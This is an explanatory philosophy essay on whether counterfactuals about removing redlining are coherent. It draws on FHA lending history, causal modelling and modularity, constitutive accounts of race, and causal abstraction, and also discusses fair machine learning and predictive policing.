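# Counterfactuals About Removing Unjust Institutions: Is "What If There Had Been No Redlining?" a Coherent Question?

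## What does it mean to imagine American cities without redlining?

Redlining is the practice of denying or restricting mortgage credit and insurance in a neighbourhood because of who lives there. Federal Reserve History's *Redlining* (2023) explains that lenders rejected applicants because of their address, even when the applicants personally qualified for a loan. In the United States, federal agencies and private lenders practised redlining most widely between the 1930s and the 1960s, especially against Black neighbourhoods, and Congress outlawed it in 1968. Many explanations of racial inequality today depend on a claim about what would have happened without redlining, such as that more Black families would have owned their homes or that cities would now be less segregated. Philosophers call this kind of claim a counterfactual. Its "if" part, here "if there had been no redlining", is the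 antecedent.

Historians who call redlining a cause of something commit themselves to a claim about what would have happened without it. Health researchers need such claims to work out how much illness a policy accounts for. Wien, Miller and Kramer (2023), in *Structural racism theory, measurement, and methods*, reviewed 138 articles on structural racism and health amid concern that such work often leaves unclear how disease is actually produced. Courts compare a claimant's position with the one the claimant would have held without the wrong, and people who seek reparations make the same comparison for whole groups. Some computer scientists test whether a prediction is fair by asking how it would have changed had a person's race or sex been different, a method that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) describe and criticise in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*

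Critics reply that redlining was so closely tied to other unjust institutions that nobody can imagine removing it while leaving the others in place. Whether they are right depends partly on what redlining was and partly on what it means to remove it.

### Maps, insurance rules and private lenders

Popular accounts of redlining usually begin with coloured maps. Congress created the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC) in 1933 to rescue homeowners who had fallen behind on their mortgages in the Depression. By June 1936 it had bought nearly a million troubled loans from private lenders and refinanced them on easier terms. From 1935 its staff also surveyed more than 200 cities and graded each neighbourhood from A to D, based on local real-estate professionals' opinions about lending there, and shaded the D areas red on maps. Almost all the Black residents of these cities lived in red areas, as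 did about half the white residents of the major cities.

The maps had little to do with the HOLC's own lending, however. According to *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s* (Fishback, Rose and colleagues, 2021), the corporation had made 90 percent of its loans before the mapping began, and it lent freely in areas that it later coloured red. In Baltimore, about 10 percent of its borrowers were Black, compared with 4 percent of the city's homeowners.

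The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which Congress established in 1934, redlined through the insurance it provided on private lenders' loans. In return, the lenders had to offer lower interest rates, smaller down payments and longer terms. The law required the loans to be "economically sound". FHA staff took that to exclude any property in a neighbourhood where Black people lived or might come to live, because they expected house values there to fall before the borrower had repaid.

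The FHA destroyed its records of where it had insured loans, so Fishback and colleagues used county land records to trace over 16,000 HOLC and FHA loans in Baltimore, Peoria and Greensboro. They found 25 FHA-insured loans to Black borrowers in Baltimore, one in Greensboro and none in Peoria. In 1935 and 1936, before the HOLC finished its maps of the three cities, the FHA was already avoiding the areas those maps would mark red, and its pattern of lending hardly changed afterwards. The sample is small, and the researchers picked these cities because their land records were online. But the cities differ a good deal in size and region, and the FHA avoided the same kinds of neighbourhood in all of them.

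An exception in Baltimore helps to show how the FHA's lending rule worked. Eleven Black homeowners with FHA loans lived in Morgan Park, a prosperous and rather isolated neighbourhood whose deeds admitted only Black residents. FHA underwriters objected to racial mixture and racial change, and saw little risk of either there. But their rule in favour of new, racially stable neighbourhoods still excluded nearly all Black borrowers, because white developers almost never built new housing for Black buyers.

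Private lenders had restricted credit by race before the HOLC or the FHA existed, and the HOLC's surveyors largely recorded what real-estate professionals already believed. The FHA then gave private lenders a common standard. One Baltimore lender remarked in January 1937 that an FHA-insured mortgage on a block supplied "a gauge by which to judge mortgage loans on other properties". But savings and loan associations, local mortgage lenders that saw the FHA as a competitor, kept lending in places it excluded, with larger down payments or shorter terms where they saw more risk. The historian Robert Gioielli, whom Brown (2023) quotes in *Pair HOLC Maps with FHA Maps to Tell a More Complete Story*, fears that blaming federal officials has become too easy and hides the role of local businesses that backed segregation in every city.

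"No redlining" could mean no HOLC maps, no racial rule at the FHA, or no discrimination by any mortgage lender. Based on evidence from Fishback and colleagues, the FHA might have insured loans in much the same places without the maps. Removing the FHA's racial rule would have changed more.

The federal policy ended gradually. In 1948 the Supreme Court ruled that courts could not enforce racial covenants, deed clauses that barred people of a given race from living in a house. *Executive Order 11063* (Kennedy, 1962) directed federal agencies to prevent racial discrimination in mortgage lending, but only for loans that the government would insure or guarantee from then on. The *Fair Housing Act* (1968) extended the ban to commercial mortgage lenders in general. After the end of that year, they could not lawfully refuse a housing loan, or offer worse terms, because of the race of the applicant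 or of the home's current or future occupants. Community groups were still collecting evidence of redlining in the 1970s.

### The institutions around redlining

The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) tied its lending rules to zoning, covenants and schools. Under the 1938 edition of its *Underwriting Manual*, a new subdivision could generally earn a high rating for protection from "adverse influences" only if it had effective zoning (local rules about what owners may build and where) or restrictive covenants. The recommended covenants included a ban on occupancy "except by the race for which they are intended". A neighbourhood also lost standing if its children had to attend school with many pupils of "an incompatible racial element".

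Writers on the subject usually add school funding, employment and policing. American school districts raise much of their money from local property taxes, which ties school budgets to house prices. Where people live affects which jobs they can reach and how the police treat their neighborhoods, and their earnings affect where they can live. The preamble to Kennedy's order, an early official statement of this idea, describes housing discrimination as a source of other forms of discrimination and segregation.

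Philosophers call systematic disadvantage structural injustice when it comes from institutions, norms and practices working together, and not only from individual wrongdoers. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young, whose account Soon (2021) discusses in *Social structural explanation*, held that it arises as many people and organisations pursue their own goals, mostly within accepted rules. For example, suburban homeowners who care only about house values, schools and parks may vote for land-use rules that price out poorer families, many of them Black, and the result can be the same as if the voters had been openly racist. Health researchers use a similar idea when they write about structural racism. Wien and colleagues adopt a definition that refers to "mutually reinforcing" systems and interconnected institutions.

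If that is right, someone might understandably doubt that we can remove redlining alone from American history. But this doubt is hard to assess until we specify what else would change and what would stay the same.

### A small causal model

A causal model is a set of variables together with an account of how each depends on the others. Researchers often draw it as a diagram, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Take a chain of three variables:

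lending rule → segregation → wealth

Let R be 1 if the FHA refuses to insure loans in Black and mixed neighbourhoods, and 0 if it does not. Let S be the city's level of segregation on a scale from 0 to 100, and W the wealth of a typical Black family in thousands of dollars. Suppose, with invented numbers, that

S = 40 + 30R + u

W = 130 − S + v

In the first equation, the lending rule adds to segregation because cheap insured loans help white families move to new suburbs that are closed to Black buyers. The 40 stands for the segregation that would exist without the rule. A number above zero is reasonable, since segregation rose in American cities in every decade from 1900 to 1930, before the FHA existed. In the second equation, segregation reduces Black wealth, perhaps because houses in segregated Black neighbourhoods gain less value. The terms u and v cover other differences between cities.

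The lending rule has its own causes, such as the views of FHA economists and the wishes of builders. An intervention overrides these causes by changing one part of the system from outside, leaving the other mechanisms as they were. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, the intervention that abolishes the rule is do(R = 0). It replaces the model's equation for R with R = 0 and leaves the equations for S and W unchanged.

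In an average city, where u and v are both zero, the rule gives S = 70 and W = 60. After the intervention, S falls to 40 and W rises to 90. The model implies that the rule cost the typical Black family 30 thousand dollars.

To answer the question for one particular city, we also need u and v, which represent that city's peculiarities. Suppose a city with the rule had S = 75 and W = 50. Solving the equations gives u = 5 and v = −5. Keeping those values and setting R to 0 gives S = 45 and W = 80. This is the counterfactual proper, what would have happened in that city, with its own history and bad luck, if the FHA had not had the rule.

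The procedure depends on modularity, the assumption that each mechanism in the model can change without changing the others. The philosopher James Woodward, whom Hu and Kohler-Hausmann quote, uses modularity to test whether a model has separated the world's mechanisms correctly: "distinct mechanisms should be changeable (in principle) independently of one another". Because the change need only be possible in principle, nobody has to be able to go back and rewrite FHA policy, but the equation that links segregation to wealth must be one that would still have held if someone had rewritten that policy in 1934.

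### Fixing mechanisms, not outcomes

People often say that a counterfactual changes one thing and "holds the rest fixed". In the example, "the rest" means the two equations, along with u and v. Segregation and wealth take whatever new values the equations give them. If they were also held fixed, there would be no effect to find.

Dropping the FHA's rule while holding segregation at 70 answers a different question. With R at 0, the first equation gives S = 40, so keeping S at 70 takes a second intervention that forces segregation to stay high by some other means. Wealth is then 130 − 70 = 60, exactly as before, and redlining appears to have done no harm. Researchers hold a variable fixed in this way when they want to know whether a cause acts by more than one route. If the lending rule also reduced wealth directly, by keeping Black families from buying homes at all, changing R while holding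 S at 70 would isolate that part of the harm. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann describe this technique, called the controlled direct effect. It leaves out the harm the rule did by increasing segregation.

Much of the apparent paradox in imagining cities without redlining comes from confusing these two ways of holding things fixed. An intervention on the lending rule keeps the arrangement by which local property taxes pay for schools, but lets school budgets change with house prices. A sceptic may instead picture a city that is hard to believe in, where Black families in 1950 can borrow on the same terms as anyone else but still live on the same blocks, have the same savings, and send their children to the same poor schools.

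Short statements of the theory can easily cause this confusion. Soon, for example, summarises Woodward as saying that an intervention on a cause must make a difference to the effect "without changing any other variables in the system". Read literally, this would mean that the lending rule in the chain could not be a cause of wealth, since it affects wealth only by changing segregation. Woodward actually requires only that the intervention not affect the outcome by a route that bypasses the supposed cause. If the law that abolished the lending rule had also provided a cash grant to every Black family, it would have violated this requirement, and the rise in wealth afterwards would not show how much the rule had reduced their wealth.

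This distinction does not settle whether modularity holds for American housing. Suppose that, without the FHA's rule, suburbs would have passed stricter zoning laws to keep Black families out. A model with a separate equation for how suburbs choose their zoning can handle this, because zoning changes with R while the mechanism behind it stays the same. The three-variable model has no such equation, and the effect of zoning is included in the number 40. If abolishing the rule would have raised that number to 60, segregation would have fallen only from 70 to 60, and the true cost of the rule would have been 10,000 dollars, not 30,000.

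## Why might removing one unjust institution be incoherent?

Under the modularity assumption, a researcher can remove the FHA's lending rule from a model and leave every other mechanism in American housing unchanged. The best-developed argument against assuming modularity in social life is about sex and race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that modellers cannot change a person's sex or race alone, because many of the things they draw as effects of sex or race are part of what sex and race are. Critics can extend this argument to institutions only if they add a premise.

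### Sex and admissions at Berkeley

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main example comes from a 1970s study of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. The university admitted 44 percent of the men who applied and 35 percent of the women, but within individual departments women did about as well as men and sometimes slightly better. The overall gap arose because women more often applied to departments with many applicants for each place.

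Pearl draws the case as a causal model with three variables. Sex affects admission directly, and it also affects which department a person applies to, which in turn affects admission:

sex → admission

sex → department → admission

Pearl treats the direct arrow as intentional discrimination. To isolate it, a researcher would intervene on both department and reported sex. For example, the university could make everyone apply to the mathematics department, and the researcher would compare the admission rate if all applicants reported being men with the rate if all reported being women. Any difference must come from the direct arrow, provided that fixing the department does not change how the admissions committee responds to an applicant's sex.

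Hu and Kohler-Hausmann doubt that this condition holds. They call mathematics a "male-y thing", meaning that more men than women apply to study it and that the people who judge applications associate it with men. In their view, such facts are part of what it means to be a man or a woman in this society. If as many women as men applied to study mathematics, being a woman would have a different social meaning, and a committee that now rates women lower might respond to them differently. An intervention on department choice would then also change the mechanism behind the direct arrow, so the model would not be modular.

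They call this relation constitutive, meaning that one thing is part of what another is, rather than a cause of it. In their analogy, belief in the resurrection of Christ is part of what Catholicism is, so it makes little sense to treat the two as separate variables and measure the effects of Catholicism without the belief. Individual Catholics can skip Mass or reject the pope's authority. But if all Catholics replaced Sunday Mass with a Saturday service at a synagogue, a modular model would still treat Catholicism as the same religion, with the same effects as before.

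Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that department choice is part of sex in this way by appealing to what makes discrimination wrong. Suppose an admissions officer rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. The officer is being irrational and unkind, but this differs from rejecting women because attached earlobes have no wider social significance. If schools and families steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, the rejection would start to look like discrimination. So sex, as a ground of discrimination, must include social arrangements as well as a bodily trait.

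That is a good reason to think some social facts are part of sex as a status, but it does not establish which ones. The pattern of applications to Berkeley could be an effect of women's status without being part of it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann similarly concede that papal infallibility must be treated together with Catholicism only if it is constitutive of Catholicism.

Their argument has roughly this form:

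1. A causal model can show what changing one thing alone would do only if its mechanisms are modular.
2. If one thing is part of what another thing is, nobody can change the part and leave the whole as it was.
3. Many supposed effects of sex and race are part of what sex and race are.
4. So a causal model that treats them as separate variables cannot show what changing any one of them alone would do.

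### From race to institutions

When the argument concerns race, the parts that make it up include institutions. Hu's essay *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (Phenomenal World, 2019) discusses an experiment in which the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers identical fictitious résumés under names such as Greg and Jamal. Employers called back applicants with names like Greg more often, and the usual conclusion is that the gap measures the effect of race. Hu replies that being shut out of certain schools and jobs may be part of what it is to be Black in the American labour market. If so, two résumés that differ only in name capture very little of the difference that race makes. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, describe race as "structurally embedded in virtually all major social institutions".

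A critic of counterfactuals about redlining can argue that if nobody can change race alone because it is bound up with so many institutions, perhaps nobody can change one of those institutions alone either. Some definitions of structural racism encourage this view. In *What Structural Racism Is (or Is Not) and How to Measure It*, Dean and Thorpe (2022) reserve the term for racism that works through several interacting institutions. They argue that a study which measures only residential segregation captures racism in one institution but misses the interaction between institutions.

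The extended objection is as follows:

1. The question of what would have happened without redlining has an answer only if redlining could have been absent while the mechanisms of other institutions stayed as they were.
2. Redlining was so entangled with zoning, covenants, school funding, employment and policing that their mechanisms could not have stayed as they were without it.
3. So the question has no answer.

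The argument about sex and race relies on the claim that one thing is part of another. Calling these institutions "entangled" might mean the same, or it might mean only that they affected one another, in which case we should expect that removing redlining would have had wide effects. The opening premise may also be too strict, since a mechanism could change in a way we can describe.

### The Counterfactual Independence test

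Some philosophers who write about algorithmic fairness have stated the extended objection in order to defend their own moral test for evidence, the Counterfactual Independence Principle.

The argument starts with two systems that tell police where to go. A predictive policing algorithm uses records of past crime, while a camera system records offences as they happen. Both may send officers to the same segregated neighbourhoods, where injustice has contributed to the amount of crime. Yet acting on the algorithm's output seems worse than acting on the camera system's. Checking only whether race influenced the output cannot explain this difference, because race influenced both outputs by unjust routes.

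The test asks whether the evidence would still be evidence in a similar world without the injustice. It has four steps:

1. Identify the mechanism that makes the evidence relevant to the outcome.
2. Decide whether that mechanism is part of structural injustice.
3. If it is, imagine a nearby world without the unjust mechanism, and ask whether the evidence would still bear on the outcome.
4. If it would, the evidence passes. Otherwise it fails.

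For records of past crime, the mechanism might be this chain:

minority neighbourhood → redlining → segregation → disinvestment → underfunded schools → limited employment → concentrated poverty → more crime

Redlining and segregation were unjust. The proponents reason that if they had never occurred, a neighbourhood's location would probably no longer predict its crime, so the algorithm's evidence fails the test. The video passes because a camera would still show where an offence took place and who committed it.

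Some crime records pass the test. Crowds around a train station distract people and make thieves hard to spot, so records of past thefts there would help predict new ones even in a just society. The result depends on why the evidence is informative, so it can differ between two sets of police records.

To pass the test, evidence must still predict the outcome once injustice is removed, even if the trait it concerns becomes less common. Suppose that type 2 diabetes makes a drug less effective, and that poor access to healthy food and preventive care has made diabetes more common in disadvantaged communities. In a just society fewer people there would have diabetes, but the drug would still work less well in those who did, so diabetes passes. Unstable housing may also predict poor results, because patients miss appointments or have nowhere to store their medicine. It fails the test because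 a fairer society would remove these obstacles. The proponents think failure counts against using evidence to punish people or deny them something, and in favour of using it to help them, for example by arranging transport to the clinic.

The test's proponents hold that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument does not apply to it, because the test removes an unjust process without changing anyone's race. They then consider the extended objection that nobody can imagine removing redlining "without unraveling the entire social fabric". They reply that this "goes too far", because it would mean that nobody could assess any causal relation apart from structural injustice, yet the laws of physics explain how a camera records movement and why a bridge stands, whatever the history of the city around them.

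They also answer a more modest objection, that nobody could know what a world without such injustice would be like. They reply that all counterfactuals involve some uncertainty and that reasonable confidence is enough. For example, eyewitnesses in a just society would almost certainly still report fleeing suspects. ZIP codes would probably stop predicting creditworthiness, because they now predict it by reflecting racial differences in access to wealth.

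### Do the replies succeed?

Cameras would work without redlining, whether the FHA had insured loans to Black buyers and private lenders had followed its example, or suburbs had responded by passing stricter zoning laws. We can therefore know that video would still be good evidence without choosing between these histories. Some questions have the same answer in every version of the world without redlining, but that does not make "the world without redlining" well-defined.

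The answers to most questions about redlining depend more on the details. In the simple model of lending, segregation and wealth, the harm from the FHA's rule depended on whether suburbs would have passed stricter zoning laws without it.

A critic can argue that the mechanisms behind house prices, school budgets and police patrols depend on one another without claiming that injustice affects everything, including physics. The proponents come closer to answering this argument when they list supply and demand among the social mechanisms that do not depend on injustice. But the prices that supply and demand produce would still depend on who could borrow and where they were allowed to live.

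The verdict against predictive policing is less secure than the verdict in favour of cameras. It holds only if the link between neighbourhood and crime would break. Removing redlining alone might not break that link, because covenants and other private discrimination could have sustained much of the segregation. The proponents imagine a society that never had redlining or segregation. This makes their verdict more plausible, but such a society is hardly a "nearby" world, and the verdict no longer depends on redlining in particular.

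The proponents' ZIP code example has a similar difficulty. In a society without residential segregation by race, a ZIP code would by definition reveal little about a borrower's race. It might still reveal income if richer families paid more to live in pleasanter areas. Whether it would predict creditworthiness depends on how much economic inequality remains, and calling the society "just" does not settle that without a theory of justice. The proponents are right that uncertainty alone does not make a question incoherent, but this question does not specify the remaining inequality, and more evidence could not supply it.

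### Can race and redlining be treated differently?

The proponents accept the objection for race but reject it for institutions, and there is a good case for doing so. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument concerns social categories, whereas the FHA's lending rule was a policy that officials wrote down, applied to particular loans and could have written differently. Private lenders restricted credit by race before the FHA existed, so at least their practice could exist without the FHA's rule. The philosopher Lauren Ross gives a causal account of how social structures, including public policies, explain outcomes by acting as constraints. If Ross is right, a policy can itself be a cause, and we can ask what its absence would have changed.

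Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not extend the argument to institutions. They allow that constitutive features can change. For example, the pope could renounce infallibility, and Catholicism would then mean something different. They recommend asking how the social meaning of a group would change if its constitutive elements did, which is a counterfactual question about altering social practices. They reject the assumption that the group would keep the same meaning and effects. In their 2024 article, they add that they do not consider empirical tests of discrimination impossible, but they think researchers who design such tests must state and defend a theory of what race is and a theory of fair treatment.

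Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare altering a social category to removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule. What remains is no longer water and shouldn't be expected to behave like it, but a chemist can still study it. They say the altered category would be one "of which we have little familiarity". That is a serious problem for anyone making predictions, but it does not make the question incoherent.

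It is harder to treat race and redlining differently if housing is part of race. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) defends causal models of race by treating race as a higher-level summary of the social facts that make it up. It discusses thick versions of social constructionism, some of which count housing conditions among those facts. On such a view, removing redlining would change what it is to be Black in the imagined society, so a claim like "more Black families would have owned their homes" uses a category whose meaning has shifted.

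A historian can avoid some of this difficulty by asking about particular people, such as the Baltimore families whose mortgages the FHA would not insure. Their names and addresses identify them, whatever race would have come to mean without redlining. It is harder to say how employers, teachers and police officers would have treated these families, because that would have depended on how a society without redlining understood race.

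Redlining relied on racial categories, but an agency can stop using a category even if everyone else keeps using it. In 1962, Kennedy ordered federal agencies to do roughly that for new loans.

### Four different worries

People who say unjust institutions are too entangled to remove one at a time may have any of four worries: that the institutions are parts of one another, that they cause one another, that "no redlining" is ambiguous, or that nobody could know what would have happened without redlining.

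The worry about parts is closest to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument. If redlining was part of what a segregated suburb was, nobody could remove the redlining and keep the suburb exactly as it was. But two institutions can belong to the same larger system without being parts of each other. *Quantifying Older Black Americans’ Exposure to Structural Racial Discrimination* describes an attempt to build a scale on which segregation, credit ratings and access to jobs would all be signs of one underlying thing, structural racism. The researchers came to find this unsatisfactory because they thought segregation, police violence and media images also cause and reinforce one another. On their account, segregation is both a manifestation of structural racism and a cause of police violence. So even if removing redlining would by definition change the system it belonged to, this does not tell us what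 would happen to the other institutions in that system.

If institutions cause one another, removing redlining might have had little effect, perhaps because another institution would have had the same effects. Dean and Thorpe quote a warning by the health researchers Gil Gee and Chandra Ford that dismantling one system "may yield little effect without simultaneous efforts on another system". This warning may be true, and it would be bad news for reformers, but it is a claim about what would happen if someone removed a single institution, so it assumes that the question makes sense.

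Ambiguity is different from incoherence, and Hu gives an example of it in *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (Phenomenal World, 2019). Jamal, who is Black, has a grade average of 3.7 at a mostly Black high school. If he had been white, he might have had the same grades at the same school. He might instead have had a 3.9 there, to allow for the gap between the school's Black and white students, or a 3.82 at a mostly white school nearby. Each version reflects some fact about racial inequality, and the facts alone do not determine which white student an employer should compare him with.

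The boundaries of an institution can be unclear in the same way. In another of Hu's essays, Phenomenal World's *Direct Effects* (2020), two researchers agree on all the causal facts about race and wages but reach different figures for the "direct effect" of race, because one treats the racial division of the labour market as a separate variable and the other treats it as part of how race affects wages. Imagining the removal of redlining requires a similar choice about the FHA's recommendation of racial covenants. We could count it as part of redlining and remove it along with the lending rule, or count it as a separate practice and leave it in place. These are different questions, though each may be coherent.

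Finally, a clear question may have an answer that nobody can find. Researchers usually estimate a policy's effect by comparing people it reached with people it did not. In *Racism Counterfactuals in Health Research*, Bell, Blackson and colleagues (2025) argue that racism leaves no untouched group to serve as the comparison. Studies that use white Americans as the comparison group treat them as unexposed, although they live in the same system and benefit from it. For instance, housing programmes that excluded Black families left white families better off than they would have been without the programmes. Bell and colleagues cite the epidemiologist Nancy Krieger's view that the right comparison is with what would happen if racism did not exist.

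Since no one can observe that world, some health researchers look for smaller changes that actually happened. Vable, Bailey and Raifman (2022), in *Plausible counterfactuals in the study of structural racism and population health*, point to research on bans on affirmative action and on California's Proposition 47, which reclassified drug possession from a felony to a misdemeanour. In the Proposition 47 study, racial disparities in drug arrests shrank after the change. California changed that law without rebuilding the rest of its society, which suggests that single policies can change on their own. But the FHA used one underwriting manual nationwide, so researchers have no American cities from the same period where it operated without its racial rule.

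## Are unjust institutions causes of one another, or parts of one another?

Someone who calls redlining inseparable from segregation may mean that redlining caused segregation or that it was part of segregation. Changing a part always changes the whole, but an effect can stay the same when one of its causes changes, if something else sustains it. For example, dropping a football team's goalkeeper changes the line-up by definition, but whether the team then loses more often is a causal question whose answer depends on the other players.

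If redlining was a cause of segregation, we can imagine that it never happened and use evidence to work out how much segregation would have remained. If it was part of segregation, some of the change in segregation from removing it follows from the definition of segregation, and evidence about housing markets has no bearing on that portion.

### A test for separate variables

Woodward's requirement that distinct mechanisms be independently changeable, at least in principle, applies to the links in a causal model, such as the link from lending to segregation. The variables at the two ends of a link must also be separate. Woodward's *Downward Causation and Levels* proposes a test for this called independent fixability. A set of variables passes if interventions could set each one to any value it can take while other interventions set the rest to any of theirs. For two variables X and Y, do(X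 = x) and do(Y = y) must be possible together for every x and y.

A combination counts as "possible" here if it doesn't contradict logic, mathematics, the meanings of words or the basic description of the system's states, even if causes prevent it from ever occurring. The philosopher David Lewis's example of an impossible combination is saying "hello" loudly without saying "hello". Because nobody can do this, neither saying "hello" nor saying it loudly causes the other.

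Woodward also points out that wholes and parts are things, whereas the causes and effects in a model are variables. A nerve cell's membrane contains channels that let charged particles through. The voltage across the whole membrane affects how well the channels conduct, and the currents through the channels change the voltage. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who modelled the nerve impulse, tested this with a voltage clamp, a device that holds the membrane at a chosen voltage regardless of the current through the channels. Researchers can alter the channels while the clamp holds the voltage steady. The voltage and the conductances are therefore separate variables, although the channels are parts of the membrane.

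Something can be part of a system and still be causally affected by it. A bank is part of a city's housing market, for example, and prices across that market can affect how much the bank lends. But two things can influence each other without being parts of each other. The philosopher Carl Craver proposed that if changing either of two activities changes the other, this mutual manipulability is a sign that one partly constitutes the other. Woodward objects that ordinary causal loops also meet this criterion. So when health researchers describe racist systems as "mutually reinforcing", they give no reason to think that the systems are parts of one another.

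### Which pairs pass?

The FHA's lending rule and where people live pass the test. American cities were growing more segregated before the FHA existed, so segregation is possible without the rule. The rule never existed in an evenly mixed city, but it could have without contradiction. The FHA would have refused to insure anything there. It would probably have dropped the rule quickly, but that is a prediction about causes.

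The answer changes if "redlining" refers to a pattern of loans. If a researcher measures it as the gap in lending between Black and white neighbourhoods, it cannot exist in an evenly mixed city, which has no such neighbourhoods to compare. It is safer to model the policy and the lending pattern as separate variables.

Redlining and structural racism fail the independence test under many definitions of structural racism. If structural racism is a score that counts the discriminatory housing practices in force, nobody can set the score to zero while redlining continues. Dean and Thorpe's definition is harder to classify because it requires several interacting institutions. Redlining alone would not qualify as structural racism, and other institutions could produce structural racism without redlining, so the pair passes. But the set fails once we add covenants and their interaction with redlining,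 because the two practices could not reinforce each other while structural racism was absent. A pair can therefore pass even when one member helps to make up the other, and we find the failure only by including the other constituents.

Whether segregation is separate from a neighbourhood's social meaning depends on what "social meaning" refers to. It can refer to what people believe about a place, such as the FHA's expectation that house values would fall where Black families lived. Underwriters could have held that belief about a mixed city, and in Morgan Park they saw little risk in a neighbourhood that was entirely Black. Such beliefs are therefore separate from segregation, and each may have helped cause the other. "Social meaning" can also refer to a status, such as being the Black side of town. No district can have that status in a city where Black and white families are evenly spread,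 so segregation is part of it.

Specifying dates removes some of the remaining confusion, because part-whole relations usually hold at a single time, while causes precede their effects. The FHA's rule in 1938 may have been part of the structural racism of 1938. It may also have caused much of the state of American cities in 1970, but it was not part of that state. A stage of a long process cannot cause the process it belongs to, so redlining did not cause "housing discrimination from 1900 to 1970", though it could have caused the later stages.

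Passing the test does not establish modularity. The lending rule and segregation are separate variables. But without the rule, houses in Black neighbourhoods might have gained more value, in which case each point of segregation would have reduced Black families' wealth by less. The equation linking segregation to wealth would be wrong unless it also included the rule as a variable.

### Structure as a whole and structure as a constraint

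Social theorists disagree about whether social structure explains people's lives the way a whole explains its parts or the way a cause explains its effects. The philosopher Sally Haslanger describes a structure as a network of positions that people occupy, linked by social practices. She explains what individuals do by their place in this larger whole. She compares this to a dog treat inside a ball that someone throws over a hill. The treat goes where it does because the ball does. In one of her social examples, Lisa quits her job because childcare is expensive and her husband earns more. Lisa's position explains her decision even if she rejects traditional ideas about women.

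In *What is social structural explanation?*, Ross (2023) keeps Haslanger's idea that structures constrain people but drops the part-whole relation. If a treat is inside a ball, moving the ball moves the treat at the same moment, so nobody can change the supposed cause alone to see what happens to the effect. People also belong to many wholes that don't explain what happens to them. A man who loses his job because the city cancels his early bus also belongs to a family and perhaps a church, but neither explains why he lost it.

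Ross treats structure and individual choice as interacting causes, like a torch's battery and switch, each of which makes a difference only when the other is in the right state. A structure is a special kind of cause, a constraint, with four further features:

1. It limits which outcomes are possible.
2. People usually think of it as external to the process it limits.
3. It changes slowly compared with the other causes.
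4. It shapes or guides the outcome without triggering it.

The FHA's rule fits this description well. A Black family in Baltimore could decide to apply for a mortgage, but the rule largely determined whether an insured one was available. We can ask what the same decision would have led to without the rule.

Ross has the stronger argument about policies, though Haslanger could keep most of her account. The positions of the ball and the treat can't be fixed independently, but whether the ball has a hole and where the treat lands can be, and the hole can affect where the treat lands. Similarly, individuals can be parts of a structure and still be causally affected by it, provided we choose the right variables.

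Ross's account is less helpful for understanding how two institutions are related, since it mainly concerns how structures limit individuals who cannot limit them in return. The FHA and zoning affected each other. The FHA's preference for zoned subdivisions gave builders and suburbs a reason to want zoning, and zoning then affected where the FHA would insure mortgages.

Soon's *Social structural explanation* covers a wider range of structures. The formal ones include federal housing policy, discriminatory lending and zoning. The informal ones include norms about whom people socialise with, which can lead them to separate by race even in a cafeteria with open seating. Soon also distinguishes the causes that began a pattern from those that maintain it, and at different points lists redlining under each. These are causal claims about particular practices, most of which seem independently fixable.

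Some structural explanations hold regardless of what individuals are thinking. Soon compares them to explaining why a sealed flask of water cracks when the water boils. The heat and the seal make a crack almost certain, no matter which molecules break the glass. Similarly, restrictive zoning can keep suburbs segregated regardless of its supporters' motives.

Soon is more doubtful about the largest structures. Capitalism, patriarchy and white supremacy each consist of many related norms, practices and material conditions, so it is probably impossible to manipulate them independently of other variables. Structural racism seems to belong on this list. If so, we need a way to talk about the effects of structural racism and redlining without treating the two as separate causes.

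### Causal abstraction

Mossé and colleagues offer such a method, called causal abstraction. They trace much of the dispute about race to the assumption, shared by critics and defenders of causal models, that all the relevant variables must go into one model. They instead use two models at different levels of detail.

Their example is a bird trained to peck at red objects. In the low-level model, the exact shade of an object (crimson, scarlet, cyan or turquoise) causes the bird to peck or not. In the high-level model, the cause is simply whether the object is red or blue. An alignment is a function, written τ, that translates low-level values into high-level ones:

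τ(crimson) = τ(scarlet) = red

τ(cyan) = τ(turquoise) = blue

Nobody can turn a crimson object blue and leave it crimson, so a model that included both colour and shade would not be modular. If colour and shade are in separate models, we should expect the dependence between the models, because one is a simpler description of the other.

An alignment is easy to invent, so Mossé and colleagues add a requirement called causal consistency. We can repaint a crimson object cyan, see whether the bird pecks, and translate the result into the high-level model. Or we can first translate the change into one from red to blue and see what the high-level model predicts. The alignment is causally consistent if the two procedures give the same result for every intervention, as they do here. They would not if the bird pecked at crimson but ignored scarlet, because "make the object red" would then have no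 single result.

Perfect consistency is rare in social life, so they also allow approximate consistency. In the simplest version, almost all of the low-level changes must have effects very close to the average. Woodward imposes a similar condition on high-level causes in general. For example, a vast number of molecular arrangements give a gas the same temperature, and temperature can count as a cause of pressure because nearly all of those arrangements have the same effect on pressure.

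For race, the low-level facts might include a person's appearance, ancestry, name, schooling and housing. Intervening on race means changing enough of these facts for the alignment to assign the person a different race. This may be ambiguous, because there can be more than one way to do it. Changing "Greg" to "Jamal" on a résumé and changing "Harvard" to "Howard", a historically Black university, both alter the race that the résumé suggests, but employers may respond to them differently. In that case "the effect of race" has no single value until a researcher decides how to combine the two effects. Mossé and colleagues think it is largely an empirical question whether race groups the lower-level facts well enough to be useful as a cause.

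### Belonging to a category and changing the category

Causal abstraction also lets us separate two questions that are easy to confuse. Suppose Oona's parents forbid her to watch *Game of Thrones* because she is a child. We can ask whether they would have allowed it if she had been an adult, which requires changing her age and the ways people relate to her because of it. Or we can ask whether they would have allowed it if childhood had been different, for instance if it had not included parental control over television.

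Mossé and colleagues distinguish two kinds of racial discrimination. In attribute discrimination, the person would not have been worse off than others if their race had been different. In norm discrimination, the person would not have been worse off if race itself had been differently constituted. The first comparison moves a person from one category to another and keeps the alignment, while the second changes the alignment. Both are causal, and Mossé and colleagues do not choose between them.

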